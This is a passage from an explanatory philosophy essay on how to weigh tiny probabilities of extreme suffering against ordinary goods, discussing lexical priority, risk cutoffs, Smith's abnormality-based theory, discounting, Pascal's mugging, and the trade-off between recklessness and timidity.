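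Huemer's own solution is to give up lexical priority. If torture that is sure to happen has a finite weight W, measured by how much of some simple good would outweigh it, then a probability p of torture has weight p × W. With W at 10 billion units, a one-in-a-billion chance weighs 10 units, so we refuse Case D. The two acts in the paradox also combine without trouble. But enough happiness can then outweigh torture, which is what defenders of a threshold wanted to deny.

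### Leaving out unlikely possibilities

Lee-Stronach tries to keep lexical priority without zero tolerance. He first drops an assumption that critics often built into their models, that the worst outcomes have a value of minus infinity. Under that assumption, any chance of such an outcome, however small, gives an option an expected value of minus infinity, so all risky options come out equal.

Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* illustrates this with a doctor who can cure a fatal disease with any of three drugs, which have a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-100-million chance of causing a fatal reaction. If death has infinite disvalue, all three drugs have the same infinite expected loss, so the doctor may as well give the most dangerous one. With pairs of finite numbers like (E, R), the first number in the expected loss is 0.2, 0.01 or 0.00000001 of a death, so the safest drug is the best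 choice.

The pairs don't solve the problem of very small risks. In Lee-Stronach's example, an official must decide whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. Faster cars would please passengers but might endanger pedestrians, and she gives public safety lexical priority over passengers' pleasure. If she raises the limit, there is a 0.1% chance that pedestrians will be careless, with a loss of 1,000 units of safety. If she keeps it, there is a 45% chance of carelessness, but the loss is only 2 units. The expected losses are 1 and 0.9 units, so she has to keep the limit however much passengers would enjoy the extra speed.

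To avoid zero tolerance, he proposes ignoring any possibility that is far less likely than the most likely one, a rule he also defends in *Moral priorities under risk* (2017). Suppose the cutoff is odds of 1 to 99. If the official raises the speed limit, the odds of carelessness are 1 to 999, so she ignores that possibility. Raising the limit then has an expected harm of zero, so she can do it. But when every possibility is counted, she has chosen the option with the greater expected harm to public safety, the consideration she is supposed to put first.

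For Lee-Stronach, the right cut-off for ignoring small risks is the one that leads to the best expected results, by the lexical standard itself, when people follow it as a rule. It varies with the stakes, the quality of the evidence, and how much time and skill people have. This gives busy officials a good reason to ignore conspiracy theories, but much less reason to ignore a risk they already know about and can assess without extra time or effort. The description of Case D includes the probability, so his justification for ignoring small risks seems not to apply there, even though a defender of thresholds needs it to.

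The paradox of combined risks also returns in a new form, because the answer depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. The two acts each carry a 0.6% chance of torture. If we treat "at least one torture" as a single possibility, its odds relative to no torture are about 1 to 83, which is high enough to count. If we divide it into torture from the first act alone, from the second alone, and from both, each has odds of about 1 to 166 or less, and we leave out all three.

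Lee-Stronach thinks a moral theory must settle this by specifying which possibilities matter. Someone worried about fairness might track the risk to particular people, while someone worried about a nuclear disaster might care only whether it happens. Once the theory has specified the possibilities, the rule gives consistent advice about that decision. But someone who thinks nothing can compensate for torture presumably cares whether anyone is tortured, not which act causes it. For her, the combined risk counts even though neither separate risk does, so she can still accept both acts if she faces them one at a time.

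### Unlikely and abnormal outcomes

Smith adopts much of Lee-Stronach's approach but thinks probability is the wrong test of which risks to ignore. He imagines a pile of 10 million identical-looking pills, of which one is deadly and the rest are painkillers. If we may ignore any risk below one in five million, then we may give a friend with a headache a pill from the pile.

If ten of the pills are deadly, the chance of handing over a deadly one is one in a million, so the risk should count. But if we list each deadly pill as a separate outcome, each has a chance of one in 10 million, and we can ignore them all. Grouping equally bad outcomes fixes this case but not every case. If one of the deadly pills would kill one person, another two people, another three, and so on, we would have to list them separately and could ignore them all, although the danger is greater than before.

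Listing every outcome as finely as possible makes things worse, because each harmless pill also has only a one-in-10-million chance of being the one we pick. We would then ignore every result of handing over a pill and have nothing left to evaluate. Lee-Stronach's test of odds prevents this because it always keeps the most likely outcome, but Smith shows that dividing the other outcomes further can still change which of them count.

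Smith's solution is to measure risk in two ways. Expected values still weight outcomes by their probability, but abnormality determines which risks people may ignore. An outcome is abnormal, in his sense, if it would need a special explanation. If a sober driver in a sound car had a fatal crash on a short trip, we would want to know what went wrong. If someone picked a deadly pill at random from the pile, there would be nothing to explain, since she had to pick some pill.

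Dividing an outcome into smaller ones doesn't make them more abnormal. Suppose someone without protection spends an hour in a quarantine building and has an 80% chance of infection. The chance of infection in any given second may be tiny, but infection in that second would need no more explanation than infection during the hour. So she can't ignore the risk by considering each second separately. Smith also proves that if we keep describing outcomes more finely, his theory's results eventually stop changing.

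Under this theory, the answer to Case D depends on how the torture would come about. If a lottery machine picks one of a billion numbers and one particular number means torture, the risk counts and we must refuse. If the torture would follow only from a freak chain of events, we may ignore the risk and accept. The theory permits but does not require people to ignore such risks, so a driver who stays at home because of one makes no mistake.

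This matches how many people think about the two kinds of risk, but it is hard to see why the difference should matter to the victim, who suffers just as much either way. Smith is also troubled that his theory might allow people to ignore a high chance of torture, since an outcome can be abnormal and still fairly probable. A stricter test of abnormality when the stakes are high would reduce this danger, but he leaves the full answer for later work.

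Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers three objections from Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson. One is that someone who ignores a risk may choose an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Suppose two acts both yield 1 in every normal state of the world, but in an abnormal state one yields 1 and the other −1. If we ignore the abnormal state, the acts look equal. Smith can fix this by using ordinary expected value to break ties.

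The tie-breaker applies only when the options are otherwise equal. If two roads to the pharmacy are equally quick, it favours the one with less risk of an agonising crash. But if the more dangerous road is even a second quicker, there is no tie, and the driver may take it.

Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that Smith's theory could let people ignore risks that are easy to deal with or extremely severe. Smith answers that whether a possibility counts as abnormal depends on the evidence. Someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite may disregard the possibility that she has early Lyme disease when she books a holiday, but not once she finds a bite. He accepts that his theory sometimes allows people to ignore the most severe outcomes, and he thinks this is correct. His opponents think it is clearly wrong, and anyone who gives priority to preventing extreme suffering has a particular reason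 to side with them.

### Precaution and discounting

The problem also arises in environmental policy, where some researchers think that the risk of catastrophic climate change calls for a precautionary principle in place of expected utility. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* (2021) argues that decision theory can express this principle by placing severe harms on a higher level than ordinary costs and benefits. This avoids maximal tolerance, because a catastrophe doesn't have to be certain before it takes priority. But if regulators compare expected values level by level, the slightest difference in the chance of catastrophe overrides any ordinary cost. They would also need a test of which catastrophes are plausible enough to consider, and any test based on probability alone faces the paradox of combined risks.

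A simpler proposal is to discount very small probabilities, if necessary all the way to zero. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, this protects people from Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money and makes an incredible promise or threat. Suppose a mugger demands 1 unit, and his victim thinks he has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being able to carry out his threat. If she is a classical utilitarian, she can dismiss a threat of one torture, because the expected loss is only 0.00000001 units. But she should pay if he threatens a billion tortures and her estimate stays the same, because the expected loss is then 10 units. An intensity threshold would require her to pay even if he threatened only one torture, while discounting would let her dismiss both threats.

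Discounting can also lead us to accept a disaster that is nearly certain. Suppose we treat any chance below one in a million as zero. If 10 billion people each face Case D separately, we accept every time. The total gain is 10 billion units, but we should expect about ten people to be tortured, and the chance that nobody is tortured is less than one in 20,000. Kosonen has also written about money pumps against people who discount small probabilities, and Smith cites this work among the objections to discounting.

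*Exceeding Expectations* argues that giving up a high chance of a significant good for a minute chance of an astronomical one is optional, neither required nor forbidden. This view is based on stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a higher chance.

In Case D, refusing gives a better chance of ending at 10 or above, while accepting gives a better chance of ending at 11. Neither dominates, so either choice is permissible. This avoids fanaticism in both directions. But dominance alone would also permit accepting if the chance of torture were 50%, so anyone who relies on it needs a further principle to rule that gamble out.

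### Counting every risk

Bergman defends zero tolerance, the view that we ought to prefer any reduction in the probability of extreme suffering, however small, to any amount of ordinary happiness. He accepted this view after trying to talk himself out of it, and he admits that part of him wants to round tiny probabilities down to zero.

He argues that multiplying both sides of a trade by the same number doesn't change whether the trade is good. Suppose it is acceptable to accept a one-in-10-billion chance of a lifetime of torture in exchange for one blissful life. If we multiply both sides by 10 billion, it is also acceptable to accept one certain lifetime of torture in exchange for 10 billion blissful lives. Anyone who rejects the larger trade should therefore reject the smaller one.

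This is convincing when many people take the same risk. If 10 billion people took it, we would expect about one of them to be tortured for life, so the smaller trades would add up to roughly the larger one. It is less convincing when only one person ever takes the risk. The multiplication assumes that a one-in-10-billion chance of torture is exactly one ten-billionth as bad as torture, and people who ignore small risks deny this. Bergman adds that on some theories of physics every possibility happens somewhere, so even a tiny chance corresponds to real suffering. This strengthens his argument only if those theories are true.

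Bergman's view can handle combined risks, but it has very strange implications for ordinary decisions. Smith discusses a choice between two grocery shops. The road to one passes closer to some diplomatic buildings, which slightly raises the chance of hitting an envoy's car, disrupting vital negotiations and causing a nuclear war. If this is the only difference in the chance of extreme suffering, Bergman's view requires going to the other shop, whatever the prices.

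The other road will have dangers too, so the shopper would have to compare probabilities that nobody can estimate. She could decide by price only if the risks were exactly equal. Under the plain sum, the war might also outweigh the prices because it would be so terrible. But for any estimate of how bad the war would be, some difference in probability is small enough for her to disregard.

### The cost of avoiding fanaticism

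Cut-offs and discounting avoid recklessness by being timid. If we ignore risks below one in a million, a 0.999-in-a-million chance that 10 billion people are tortured counts for nothing. A 1.001-in-a-million chance that one person is tortured still counts, and under a threshold rule no happiness can make up for it. These rules therefore imply that we should refuse to replace the danger to 10 billion people with a very slightly more likely danger to one.

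A rule that ranks gambles by expected value can avoid recklessness about suffering only if it limits how bad suffering can be. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of such a limit, because each extra year of a bad life doesn't seem to matter less than the one before. Suppose the total badness of suffering levels off below 1 million units, along the same curve as the ceiling on happiness. In a world that already contains 10 million units of suffering, another torture would then add only about 0.45 units, less than half as much as a headache in a world without suffering. If the limit applied to each life rather than to the total, a tiny chance of enough victims could still outweigh a certain moderate harm, because the number of victims would have no limit.

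Timid rules also tend to make choices depend on people far away whom nobody can affect. Under the ceiling of 1 million on happiness, we accept Case D if there are a million people at welfare 10. If there are 1.2 million people at that level, the gain of 1 adds only about 0.000006, which is less than the expected loss of 0.00001, so we refuse. Beckstead and Thomas argue that timid rules also tend to require implausibly extreme caution, while still recommending some long shots.

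Recklessness leads to problems beyond the strange choices in the devil's story. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. She suffers 2 units if this happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 unit to her expected suffering, so the total is infinite, although she will certainly suffer only a finite amount. The plain sum with expected value therefore ranks the gamble as worse than every one of its possible results. This is a version of the St Petersburg gamble, an old puzzle about expected value. Beckstead and Thomas show that similar conflicts arise for reckless theories in general.

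Avoiding both recklessness and timidity requires giving up transitivity, and therefore every rule in the table. Many philosophers treat uncertainty between moral theories like any other uncertainty and maximise expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas argue that under this approach, anyone who gives reckless theories any probability at all must be reckless too, even if they think those theories are almost certainly wrong.
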